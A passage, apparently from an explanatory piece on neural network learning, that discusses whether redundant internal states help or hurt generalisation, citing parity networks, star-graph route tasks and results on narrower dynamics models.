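Redundancy does much less harm if the network treats equivalent states alike. For example, a network for the five-position walk could use one direction in its activation space to record the position and another to record whether the number of moves is odd or even. If the output layer uses only the first direction, whatever it learns about one version of a position also applies to the other. Van Rossem and Saxe's successful parity networks likewise stayed correct on long strings despite their many redundant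 states.

It is less clear whether redundancy helps gradient descent find these solutions. Those parity networks built a highly redundant tree first, but van Rossem and Saxe don't show that the tree was necessary. Training a network to store more than it needs to predict the next token made the star-graph task learnable, but the extra information that helped was the rest of the route, which belongs in the minimal state anyway. Teoh and colleagues found that a narrower dynamics model worked better on star graphs and Countdown, so on some tasks a tighter limit on what the state can carry makes learning easier.
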